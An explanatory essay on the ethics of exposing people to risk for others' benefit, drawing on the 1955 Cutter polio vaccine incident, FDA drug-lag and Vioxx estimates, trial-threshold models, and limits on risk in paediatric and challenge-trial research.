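# Imposing Present Risk for Future Benefit: The Ethics of Exposing People Who Do Not Gain

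## What does it mean to put some people at risk for the benefit of others?

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with actions that might harm someone, such as driving through a town, heating a house with coal or licensing a medicine. Philosophers came to the subject late. Moral theory mostly used examples in which everyone knows what each action will cause, and left uncertainty to decision theory, the study of how to choose well given what one already values. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argued that this division of labour leaves out the moral difference between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on others.

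Putting one group at risk for the sake of another raises an ethical problem, which is most acute when the benefit is urgent. For example, a vaccine that arrives a year sooner may save people who would otherwise have died waiting, but it may also kill people who would never have benefited from it.

Something close to this happened in the United States in 1955. According to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*, a history of polio vaccine publicity in Britain, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of University of Michigan researchers announcing its success. Some early lots from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live poliovirus. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, linked 204 cases of polio, three-quarters of them paralytic, and 11 deaths to Cutter's vaccine. Only 79 of the 204 patients had received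 the vaccine. Another 105 were family contacts of vaccinated people and 20 were contacts in the wider community, and six of the deaths were in these two groups. A later account from the same federal health agency, *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, gives a total of 260 cases, with a similar share (166) among people who had not been vaccinated.

The vaccine also worked. In upstate New York, Langmuir and colleagues found 4.0 paralytic cases per 100,000 vaccinated children that season and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children. If the vaccine accounts for the whole gap, vaccinating a million children prevented about 170 paralytic cases, slightly more than the 158 linked to Cutter. Doctors had given over four million injections before the Surgeon General recommended a pause on May 7. The New York figures were preliminary and did not come from a randomized trial, but the campaign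 probably prevented many more paralytic cases than it caused.

That count compares the campaign with having no vaccine at all, but the realistic alternative was a vaccine a few weeks later. New lots went out under revised safety standards from May 13, and by the autumn surveillance had found no problems with any of them. A slightly slower start might have kept most of the benefit. This is easy to say in hindsight, since officials learned of the problem from the Cutter cases.

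The 1955 case is also an imperfect example of the moral problem. Officials did not knowingly accept the danger, and a boy who caught polio from his vaccinated sister might have had the vaccine himself a month later. If officials had known the odds, had lacked a safer option, and had exposed people who could never have used the vaccine, it is not obvious how they could have justified the risk to those people.

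### Risk, expected deaths and claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of "risk". Here it means a chance of harm. *Risk imposition* means creating a risk for another person that they did not choose, for example by dropping a brick from a tall building without checking whether anyone is below. An *exposed person* is someone who bears the risk. A *non-beneficiary* is an exposed person with no prospect of sharing in the benefit the risk is taken for, such as a passer-by under the building who stands to gain nothing from the work on the roof.

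*Expected deaths* are the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's chance of dying. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas over the neighbourhood, which gives each of 10,000 residents a 0.001 chance of death. Sending the repairman gives 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas gives 10. Risk analysts often call this figure "the risk", a usage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. The figure is useful, but it doesn't show who faces the danger or how the danger is divided among them.

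A *claim* is a person's reason to object to an option, or to ask for it, because of how it affects them. Someone who lives under a flight path has a claim against air travel because loose parts may fall on her, and a passenger has a claim in its favour because he wants to get somewhere. Some authors say "complaint" instead.

The strength of the claim of the woman under the flight path depends on when one measures it. To judge *ex ante* is to consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed or helped. To judge *ex post* is to consider what happens to the people who turn out to be harmed or helped. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the difference with Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths without using aeroplanes, and each has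 a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of such an injury. Ex ante, Jeb can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm. Ex post, about ten people suffer severe injuries, and each can object to the whole injury.

As Endörfer stresses, the ex post view concerns the outcome one should expect, which can be described before the first flight takes off. He counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1/*n* of suffering it, and treats this as equivalent to near-certainty that somebody will. But if the individual risks are independent, a chance of exactly 1/*n* each makes it only about 63 percent likely, in a large population, that at least one person is harmed. With ten injuries expected, as in Jeb's case, the probability is above 99.99 percent.

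An ex post claim also does not depend on anyone being able to name the victim. Hansson compares three chemicals, each of which gives a fatal disease to an extra 5 people out of 1,000. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify each victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, which a study can detect, though no one can tell which patients owe their illness to the chemical. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 percent, an increase that cannot be distinguished from random variation. All three chemicals harm the same number of people, whether or not the victims can be identified. Investigators in 1955 were lucky to have evidence linking individual cases to the vaccine, because most of the vaccinated patients who became paralysed first lost the use of the limb that had received the injection.

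### Who is exposed, who gains and who decides

Any decision about risk involves people who are exposed to it, people who benefit and people who decide. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) bases a method of ethical analysis on these roles. The analyst identifies who holds each role, then looks for ethically troubling combinations. One person can hold several roles. A patient who chooses to try an experimental drug for her own illness holds all three. A small child at a vaccination clinic is exposed and stands to benefit, while his parents decide. The owner of a polluting factory who lives in another city decides and benefits but is not exposed to the fumes.

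The factory's neighbours are in a worse position. In Hansson's version of the example, the economic advantages to the Swedish population as a whole exceed the health risks, but people living near the plant bear all of those risks and get a much smaller share of the money. In a more extreme case, some neighbours would get no share at all and would have had no say in where the factory went, so their only role would be to bear the risk.

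It is hard to justify endangering someone who neither agreed to the risk nor stands to gain from it, because the two most natural justifications both fail. Often we can say that the person agreed to the risk. If she did not, we can sometimes say that it was a good bet for her, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. Both justifications appeal to the person's own will or interests. When neither applies, the only justification left is that other people gain.

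Requiring everyone's permission for every risk would be unworkable, because any resident could stop all driving in the town and any driver could stop the residents from burning coal. Hansson therefore proposes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by the actions of others, but that other considerations can sometimes override this right. He calls the problem of determining when they do the "exemption problem". Most of the disagreement about early release is over whether saving more lives elsewhere is enough to justify an exemption.

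A "non-beneficiary" here is someone who is exposed to a particular risk and does not gain the benefit for which that risk is run. She may still gain from other risky activities. For example, someone may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, and buy a product from a distant factory whose neighbours use the first factory's goods. She is a non-beneficiary of the factory next door, although she gains from the wider arrangement under which people put up with each other's factories. Whether those gains can make up for the risk she bears is a separate moral question.

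### The delay argument

The *delay argument* holds that delay causes deaths, so a risky product should be released sooner if it is expected to save more people than it kills. Critics of slow regulators make this argument about medicines, where the harm from delay is called drug lag, and some defenders of faster AI development reason the same way. The argument has five premises.

1. If release waits, some people will die whom an earlier release would have saved. (Empirical)
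2. Earlier release will expose people to a risk of death that waiting would remove or reduce. (Empirical)
3. The expected number of deaths that earlier release prevents is larger than the expected number it causes. (Empirical)
4. No other available option keeps most of the benefit while avoiding most of the risk. (Empirical)
5. It is permissible to impose a risk of death on some people if doing so is expected to prevent more deaths than it causes, whoever the people on each side may be. (Moral)

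It follows that earlier release is permissible. Those who want to conclude that delay is wrong need a stronger fifth premise.

Advocates tend to put most of their effort into the third premise, but the fourth deserves as much attention. If officials in April 1955 could have tested each lot of the vaccine more strictly by taking two more weeks, the decision whether to skip that testing should have depended on how many lives would be lost in those two weeks, and little on how many the vaccine saved in total.

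The empirical premises also involve some value judgments, because nobody knows the probabilities exactly and someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a possible defect in an aeroplane engine, where almost everyone would rather delay a sound aircraft than fly a faulty one. The choice is harder with a life-saving treatment, because a needless delay also kills people.

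The fifth premise is a version of what Hansson describes as the dominant approach in risk analysis, which accepts imposing a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller, 2018) points out that on such accounts benefits to many people can offset the risk to one. The premise also treats a death that the release causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent, and it gives no weight to whether the exposed people agreed. Someone could reject the premise on any of these grounds while accepting every figure in the argument.

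### The early-release case

An example with invented figures helps show where moral theories disagree. A public agency can release a treatment now or in a year. Releasing it now would prevent 100 deaths during that year. It would also expose one million people to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death each, which gives 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 expected deaths. Another year of work would remove the danger. The agency has no third option, its estimates are correct, and it has not asked the million for their consent. Everyone affected is alive today, and each death is as great a loss as any other. These assumptions make the first four premises true, so anyone who objects to the release must reject the fifth.

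The individual risk is small. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a level of fatal risk too low to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The individual risk is also about a fifth of the average risk of death from Cutter's vaccine, based on the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, which counts 10 deaths among at least 220,000 people exposed, 100,000 of them household contacts.

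The risks in the example are independent, meaning that one person's death makes nobody else's more or less likely, so the number of deaths will almost certainly be close to ten. The probability that it falls between 4 and 17 is about 97.5 percent, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. The agency in the early-release case can therefore be practically sure that its decision will kill somebody. A treatment with a single 1-in-100,000 chance of killing the entire million would also have 10 expected deaths, but it would almost certainly kill no one.

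The case comes in three versions, which differ in who can benefit. In SHARED, the exposed million are also the possible patients. In NARROW and WIDE, the exposed people cannot benefit. For example, the virus in a live vaccine might spread to people who could never have caught the disease it prevents.

| Version | Who is exposed | Who may benefit | Change in each exposed person's chance of survival | Change in each other beneficiary's chance of survival |
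|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARED | 1 million possible patients | The same 1 million | Up 10 in 100,000 and down 1 in 100,000: a net gain of 9 in 100,000 | There are no others |
| NARROW | 1 million people who cannot benefit | Another 1 million | Down 1 in 100,000 | Up 1 in 10,000 |
| WIDE | 1 million people who cannot benefit | 100 million others | Down 1 in 100,000 | Up 1 in 1,000,000 |

In all three cases, we expect 100 people to live who would have died and 10 to die who would have lived, a net gain of 90 lives. But the prospects of individuals are very different. In SHARED, an exposed person who cared only about her own survival would want the early release. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Endörfer quotes, calls cases like NARROW and WIDE "competitive at the ex ante stage", because the interests of the two groups conflict before anyone knows who will be hurt. These two cases differ in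 how much each beneficiary has at stake. In NARROW, each beneficiary's chance of survival rises by ten times as much as each exposed person's falls. In WIDE, it rises by only a tenth as much as each exposed person's falls, but there are a hundred times as many beneficiaries as in NARROW.

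## How many lives does slow drug approval cost?

The agency in the early-release case knows that waiting a year will lead to 100 deaths and that early release will lead to 10. Real regulators know neither number when they decide, and economists have spent fifty years arguing about what the numbers were, mostly for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of the patients involved agreed to take the drugs that helped or harmed them, so the economists' estimates bear on how much harm delay does but don't settle whether anyone may impose the risk on people who did not agree.

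### Two ways to get a drug wrong

A regulator can approve a drug that is useless or dangerous (a Type I error, in statistical terms) or hold back a drug that works (a Type II error). Delaying a drug that works is a temporary Type II error, and some people die before the drug arrives.

When a dangerous drug reaches the market, at least some of its victims can be identified and can sue. A man who dies of a heart attack a year before a good heart drug goes on sale is recorded as one more heart attack death, and nobody can say whether the drug would have saved him. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the American free-market think tank FEE, places such people in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that officials have an incentive to delay because they take the blame only for the visible deaths. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) likewise concludes that the FDA worries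 too much about errors of commission compared with errors of omission, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

This is a reason to suspect that regulators are too slow. To show that they are, someone has to estimate how many people died because drugs were approved late.

### The drug lag

American law has required FDA approval of a new drug's safety since 1938. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* recounts that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug when the application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer. She delayed approval, and an FDA history ties only 17 American births to the drug. Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove in well-controlled clinical studies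 that a drug works before selling it.

A Cato Institute article (2024) objects that this law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster. That seems right, since thalidomide's problem was safety, and the FDA had kept it off the market under the old law. The article also makes the much stronger claim that the 1962 law did more damage than thalidomide because it led companies to develop and sell fewer good drugs.

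The evidence for the stronger claim starts with the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 used earlier market trends to predict how many drugs with new active molecules would have appeared each year without the law. Mulligan (2021) reports in *Peltzman Revisited* that the prediction was 41 and the actual number was 16. Peltzman concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

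Losing 25 drugs a year harms patients only if the drugs would have worked. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective. If a third of Peltzman's 41 would also have been ineffective, then screening out bad drugs explains about 14 of the missing 25, and the law deprived patients of about 11 useful drugs a year. Peltzman partly answered this by showing that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it, so the screening may not have achieved much. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, raises a different problem: the slowdown began some months before the law took effect and also occurred abroad. Drug companies may have become more cautious after thalidomide even without the law.

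Comparing the United States with another country avoids part of this problem, because companies everywhere draw on the same science. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, the pharmacologist William Wardell (1973) found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. This gap is the drug lag that critics of the FDA complain about.

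Wardell also estimated, in the 1979 magazine article *Rx*, that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it "optimally" in heart attack patients. Practolol was a British beta blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart and reduces its workload. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, applies the figure to beta blockers in general and dates their arrival to 1967 in Europe and 1976 in the United States. But according to Gieringer, the FDA approved its first beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain did. American doctors therefore had a beta blocker for most of that period, though not one that the FDA had approved for preventing second heart attacks.

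### From a lag to a death toll

Estimates of this kind multiply three numbers:

deaths from delay = length of the delay × patients treated per year × reduction in each patient's risk of death

Suppose that 500,000 people a year would take a drug that cuts their risk of dying from 10 percent to 8 percent. The drug would save 10,000 lives a year, so a two-year delay would lead to 20,000 deaths that it could have prevented. The hard part of such an estimate is choosing the numbers.

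The length of the delay depends on the date from which one measures it. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, another beta blocker, to prevent second heart attacks, and estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The trial behind the decision had come out seven months earlier, but Wardell had pointed to clinical evidence from 1974 that beta blockers work for this purpose. Gieringer does the calculation from both dates.

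| Start of the delay | Length | Deaths at 6,500 a year | Deaths at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the 1981 trial | 7 months | About 3,800 | About 5,800 |
| First clinical evidence, 1974 | 7 years | About 45,500 | 70,000 |

The figure in the second row is twelve times the figure in the first. It assumes that the 1974 evidence was good enough to act on, which a cautious regulator would dispute. Both figures also assume that patients had no alternative, although doctors could legally have prescribed propranolol for the same purpose. Gieringer says that doctors were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

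The number of patients is just as hard to estimate, because doctors take up new drugs slowly. The formula still works if approving a drug a year later delays the whole pattern of use by a year, because the eventual loss is then a full year of use at the level the drug finally reaches. But sometimes uptake depends on something other than the approval date. Doctors rarely prescribed drugs for high blood pressure until a public education campaign in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the first of them came on the market. If the FDA had approved those drugs a year later, patients would have lost only a year in which few of them took the drugs.

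A pandemic vaccine should be the best case for the formula because we know which disease it prevents and roughly how many people are dying of it. Mulligan assumes that COVID-19 kills 500,000 Americans a year and that a vaccine prevents 90 percent of those deaths, so a six-month delay leads to 500,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 225,000 preventable deaths. But companies had distributed only about 14 million doses by the end of December 2020, so approval in June could not have protected the whole country in June. Mulligan replies that a delay in approval also delays manufacturing and every later step by about the same amount. This reply is weakened by the fact that the government was already paying companies to manufacture doses before approval so that factories would not have to wait.

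Gieringer also tried to estimate how many lives are lost to delay across all drugs. After talking to medical experts, he credited drugs introduced since 1950 with cutting American death rates by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. That is an average improvement of about 2 to 4 per 100,000 each year, or 3,700 to 7,600 lives in a population of about 200 million. A country that gets every drug a year late is always one year's improvement behind, so it loses that many people every year, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. Gieringer then scaled these figures to the 8 to 19 months that the FDA was taking to review important drugs. The result is 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade, with tuberculosis left out of the low estimate because its main drugs predate 1950.

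That range treats the FDA's entire review time as delay, though even an ideal review would take some time. A fairer figure would count only the months that a competent regulator could have saved. But Gieringer also leaves out strokes and other illnesses that people survive, as well as drugs that companies abandoned because approval was too expensive, and both omissions make the harm from delay look smaller than it was.

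### Whose delay is it?

The comparison with Britain is misleading if a drug is missing from American pharmacies for some reason other than the FDA. Practolol, for example, was never submitted to the FDA, as Gieringer notes, so the agency could not have approved it. Tough rules may have deterred the company from applying, but then the harm comes from the expected standard of proof, and a quicker review would not prevent it.

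Britain may also have been a poor standard for comparison. Doctors discovered practolol's serious side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use, and Gieringer lists about 1,000 British injury claims, 100 of them severe. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call it the first British drug disaster after thalidomide and argue that British drug control was less strict than the public believed. Wardell knew about the side effects and still thought practolol well worth having for heart attack patients, and he may have been right. But if Britain was approving some drugs too easily, part of the American lag was caution that patients had reason to want.

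Today other countries mostly lag behind the United States. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* compares the FDA with four other regulators, using 241 drugs approved in the United States or the European Union between 2014 and 2018. Companies submitted 70 percent of them to the FDA first. Median review times ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 months in the European Union, with the FDA at 9.6. The wait between a company's first application anywhere and its application to a given regulator varied much more, from a median of zero for the FDA to 18.5 months for Australia. When a drug reaches Australia late, the reason is usually that the company applied late, not that the regulator was slow, although the Australian figure is uncertain because 47 percent of the submission dates there are missing.

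Counting drugs also exaggerates what patients lose. Companies brought 87 percent of the drugs with moderate or high therapeutic value to the Australian regulator, but only 54 percent of those with low value. The missing drugs are therefore disproportionately ones that add little to existing treatments. Wardell's four-to-one ratio gives these drugs the same weight as a lifesaving heart drug.

### Faster review and the Vioxx problem

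Studying what happens when one regulator speeds up should be more informative than comparing countries. Congress sped up the FDA in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to meet review deadlines. Average approval times fell from 28 months in 1987–92 to 16 months after Congress renewed the act in 1997, though they had already been falling slowly before the act.

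In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure whether the extra speed was worth it. They used data on 662 drugs to estimate how much later each one would have arrived without the act. Then they calculated what companies and patients would have lost if sales of 284 drugs had started that much later. The gain from speed was between $18 billion and $31 billion, or 180,000 to 310,000 life-years if a year of life is valued at $100,000.

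The 180,000 life-years were converted from a dollar estimate, not observed in patients, and about $11 billion of that estimate is profit for drug companies. Counting only the benefit to patients, $7 billion to $19 billion, reduces the gain to between 70,000 and 190,000 life-years. Philipson and colleagues also use a value of $300,000 per life-year, which reduces the full range to between 60,000 and 103,000.

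To estimate the harm, they looked at nine drugs that were approved under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved them under the old system and that none of them did any good. Both assumptions count heavily against faster review. They counted 3,252 deaths in the FDA's database of reported side effects, or about 55,600 lost life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound, and it is still far below the gain from faster review.

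The weak point is the death count for one drug, rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks. The database contained 1,349 deaths among Vioxx users, but it only includes cases that someone suspected were side effects and chose to report. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The FDA warns that the database cannot show how often a side effect occurs.

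In 2005, a team led by the FDA scientist David Graham used a better method, comparing Californians in one large health plan who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. They scaled up the difference to all American Vioxx prescriptions and estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra heart attacks. With 44 percent fatal, that is 38,720 to 61,600 deaths.

Using Graham's numbers reverses the result, according to a recalculation published in 2024. At the 16.2 life-years per death that Philipson and colleagues used, Vioxx alone caused a loss of between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years, at least twice the largest estimate of the gain from faster review. In money, even the highest gain of $31 billion becomes a net loss of between $1 billion and $201 billion. Changing only the number of people Vioxx killed is enough to reverse the result. If we compare life-years directly, at $100,000 each, and leave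 the figures for the other eight drugs unchanged, the losses exceed the gain from faster review once Vioxx deaths pass about 9,000 on the low estimate of the gain, or 17,000 on the high one.

Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that the deaths Graham estimated were "not real deaths" and came from a mathematical model. This is true, but estimates of the lives saved by faster approval also come from a model, and a less direct one.

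A better objection is that the recalculation still assumes the FDA would never have approved Vioxx under the old system. Philipson and colleagues could reasonably make that assumption because they wanted to show that faster review does more good than harm even in the worst case, but it is much harder to defend when the result depends on it. If a slower FDA would have approved Vioxx a year later, and Merck had still withdrawn it in 2004, the act is responsible for about one year of sales out of five. A fifth of Graham's estimate is roughly 7,700 to 12,300 deaths, which is close to the break-even point. The net effect of faster review therefore depends on what the old FDA would have done with this one drug, which nobody knows.

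The Vioxx estimates also suggest that harmful drugs, like delays, can have invisible victims. When a drug causes a common disease, nobody can identify the people it harmed, as with the lung cancer chemical in Hansson's example. Gieringer's comparison misses such victims. He set his 21,000 to 120,000 deaths from delay against perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade that strict regulation prevented, and he based the second number on drug accidents reported in newspapers and medical journals. His worldwide total for 1950 to 1980 is 5,100 deaths, less than a seventh of even the low estimate for Vioxx.

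### How strict should the test be?

Instead of asking whether a regulator has been too slow overall, one can ask how much evidence it should demand for a particular disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, answer this by giving each kind of error a cost and looking for the trial design with the lowest expected cost. The numbers below come from an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

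A typical trial gives the new drug to half the patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to the other half. A score, Z, measures how much better the first group did, in units of the variation expected by chance. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and an effective one averages a positive number *d*, which grows with the size of the trial. The regulator approves the drug if Z is above a threshold λ, usually 1.96, which a useless drug passes by luck 2.5 percent of the time.

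Montazerhodjat and Lo use American data on the harm done by medical treatment to set the harm of approving a useless drug, *c*₁, at 0.07 per patient for every disease. The harm of rejecting an effective drug, *c*₂, is the severity of the disease on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assume before the trial that the drug has a 50 percent chance of being effective, and they also count the harm to patients who receive a worse treatment during the trial or wait for its result.

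For a trial of a given size, the best threshold is the point where raising it slightly would do as much harm, by blocking effective drugs, as it would do good by stopping useless ones. With bell-shaped scores this gives

λ = *d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*

The first term puts the threshold halfway between the average useless drug and the average effective one. The second lowers it when the disease is worse than the side effects.

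For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.8. The disease is ten times as bad as the side effects, so λ is about 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. Using the paper's unrounded figures, a useless drug would pass that test 27.9 percent of the time. Such a high rate is reasonable because a patient who will probably die within a year or two loses little by taking a drug that does nothing, compared with missing one that works. The same method gives 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver.

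For prostate cancer the best false-approval rate is 1.2 percent, stricter than the usual 2.5 percent. This is partly because the average case is mild, and partly because the data included 3.7 million prostate cancer patients, compared with about 23,000 for pancreatic cancer. Because the decision affects so many people, it is worth running a trial more than twice as large, which makes it possible to reject almost all useless drugs while still approving 98 percent of effective ones.

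The severity of 0.05 is an average across men whose tumours will never trouble them and men who are dying, and a dying man might reasonably want the pancreatic cancer standard. The results also depend on the starting assumption that a drug has a 50 percent chance of working. If only one candidate drug in four works, the formula gives a false-approval rate of about 16 percent for pancreatic cancer with a trial of the same size.

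The threshold may affect what share of candidate drugs work. Tetenov (2014) points out that companies often know more about their drugs than the regulator does, and that a strict test discourages them from paying for trials of drugs they expect to fail. Under a 2.5 percent rule, a company can expect to profit from testing a drug it knows is useless only if approval is worth more than 40 times the cost of the trial. Under a 27.9 percent rule, approval only has to be worth more than 3.6 times the cost. A regulator that adopted the looser rule would probably see more bad drugs, and should then tighten the rule again. This objection doesn't defeat Montazerhodjat and Lo's case for treating deadly diseases differently, but 27.9 percent is better treated as an upper limit than as a target.

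### Approving first and checking later

The FDA already relaxes its standards for some serious diseases. Since 1992, its *accelerated approval* programme has let companies sell a drug based on an early sign that it may work, such as a shrinking tumour, while they run further trials to see whether patients live longer or feel better. This is an attempt at the third option that the early-release case rules out, and the FDA limits the risk by withdrawing drugs that fail.

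The withdrawals can take a long time. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial reported in 2019 that it did not work, and the agency removed it from the market in 2023. Cancer drugs have a mixed record. In *JAMA* in 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years before. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in later trials, but the FDA had converted 29 to full approval. Patients in other countries wait longer for such drugs. Among drugs that went to the FDA first, companies submitted cancer drugs with accelerated approval to other regulators about 14 months later than comparable drugs. Whether the delay harmed those patients depends on whether the drug they were waiting for works.

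In June 2025 the FDA took another step towards faster approval, announcing a voucher scheme that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months instead of ten or twelve. The scheme can save at most the review time, and Philipson and colleagues estimate that the clinical trials before a review last two to four times as long as the review itself.

In February 2026, the FDA announced that it would normally require one good trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two successful trials it had traditionally asked for. Wardell objected to the two-trial requirement in 1979, citing a drug for a form of encephalitis, a brain infection. In a single trial of about 50 patients, the drug cut deaths from 70 percent to under 30 percent. A second trial of that size, with half the patients on a placebo, would have meant about ten avoidable deaths. The FDA found a way around its rule in that case.

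A useless drug has a 1 in 40 (2.5 percent) chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. If only one trial is required, supporting evidence will catch some of the useless drugs that a second trial would have stopped. On Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures, a single trial at the 2.5 percent threshold is still much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer, so a general move from two trials to one helps pancreatic cancer patients but adds to the risk for prostate cancer patients.

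## Where are people already exposed to risk for benefits that go to others?

Most people who take a newly approved drug have agreed to take it and hope it will help them. Even with a perfect count of the deaths from slow approval, we would therefore learn little about people who are exposed to risk without benefiting. Mass vaccination is an exception, because the people harmed and the people protected may differ.

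Better evidence comes from practices in which some of the people at risk have nothing to gain, such as medical research and traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* treats medical research as a way to approach the general question of when we may endanger some people for the potential benefit of others. The accepted limits on risk in these practices could be mistaken, but anyone who defends releasing a risky product early should be able to explain why it should be allowed to exceed them.

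### Research on children who will not benefit

Suppose a researcher needs blood samples from healthy six-year-olds to find out what level of a hormone is normal at that age. The needle hurts a little and carries a tiny risk of infection. The children gain nothing from the study and are too young to consent.

American rules set two limits on the risk in such studies when the federal health department (HHS) runs or funds them. The lower limit is *minimal risk*, which means harm or discomfort no greater or more likely than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) describes the higher limit as "a minor increase over minimal risk" and allows it only when the study is likely to produce knowledge about the child's disorder or condition. According to an HHS summary, the procedures must also be reasonably similar to what such children already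 go through. In both cases the researchers need the parents' permission, and the child's own agreement if she is old enough.

These ceilings do not apply if the study might help the child directly. The expected benefit to her must then justify the risk, and the balance between the two must be at least as good as that of the alternatives. Research regulations around the world also set no fixed ceiling for adults who consent, although most review committees still regard some risks as too high (Segal and Wendler, 2024, *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*). The strict limits therefore apply where a person neither consents nor stands to gain.

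*A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* lists three common reasons for allowing researchers to expose such a child to risk: research benefits children as a group, parents can consent on a child's behalf, and the knowledge gained can be worth the risk. The first is weak by itself, because the child who gives blood and the child who later gets better treatment are different people. The third would justify a serious risk to one child if enough others gained, so it cannot explain why the rules limit the risk to each child.

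Parental permission is a better justification, although it is not obvious that parents may risk a child's safety for strangers, since their authority over her usually exists so that they can look after her interests. A father who takes his daughter in the car to deliver a meal to a sick neighbour exposes her to a small risk for someone else's sake, and hardly anyone would say that he wrongs her. He would wrong her if he drove her through a war zone to deliver the same meal. This suggests that parents may accept small risks for a child on other people's behalf but not large ones, which is roughly what the rules allow.

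One argument for limiting a study's risks to those of daily life is that the child's parents already accept dangers of that kind. However, most everyday risks bring the child some benefit. She risks an accident at the swimming pool because she enjoys swimming and needs to learn. It doesn't follow that a researcher may add an equal risk from which she gets nothing. The standard is also vague. A child who lives beside a dangerous road faces more risk every day than a child in a quiet suburb, and it would be perverse if researchers could expose her to more risk for that reason. The phrases "minimal risk" and "minor increase" caused enough trouble that a federal advisory committee, NHRPAC, wrote a separate report on how to read them, *Clarifying Specific Portion of 45 CFR 46 Subpart D*.

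Oddly, the higher ceiling means that researchers may expose a sick child to more risk than a healthy one. Even if a girl with leukaemia is used to having needles in her spine, another one is no safer for her, and she owes future leukaemia patients no more than a healthy child does. The best defence is that researchers can learn some things about leukaemia only from children who have it. This explains why they need her, but it doesn't benefit her.

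If a study exceeds both ceilings but offers a reasonable chance of understanding or preventing a serious problem in children's health, a review board can refer it to the head of HHS. A large enough benefit to others can therefore raise the limit, but the researchers and their institution cannot make that decision alone.

*Does benefit justify research with children?* describes the problem of exposing children to research risks for others' benefit as part of a wider problem about imposing risk without consent, which also arises when a government stores radioactive waste or plans flood relief. Paediatric researchers ask a parent for written permission, which governments do not do in those cases.

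### Bystanders to medical research

A study can also endanger people who are not in it. In 2016, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and an army research institute received a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that was spreading through the Americas and had no vaccine. This would have been a *human challenge trial*, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a germ, often to test a vaccine. Zika is usually mild in adults, but it can cause severe brain damage in a fetus.

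The two institutes had an independent committee examine the ethics. In *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2017) concluded that such a trial could be justified in principle, but it was too early to run one. They estimated that the main danger to volunteers, a nerve disease called Guillain-Barré syndrome that can cause paralysis, develops in 1.1 to 2.3 of every 10,000 infected people. They judged the known risks to volunteers comparable to those of other early studies on healthy people.

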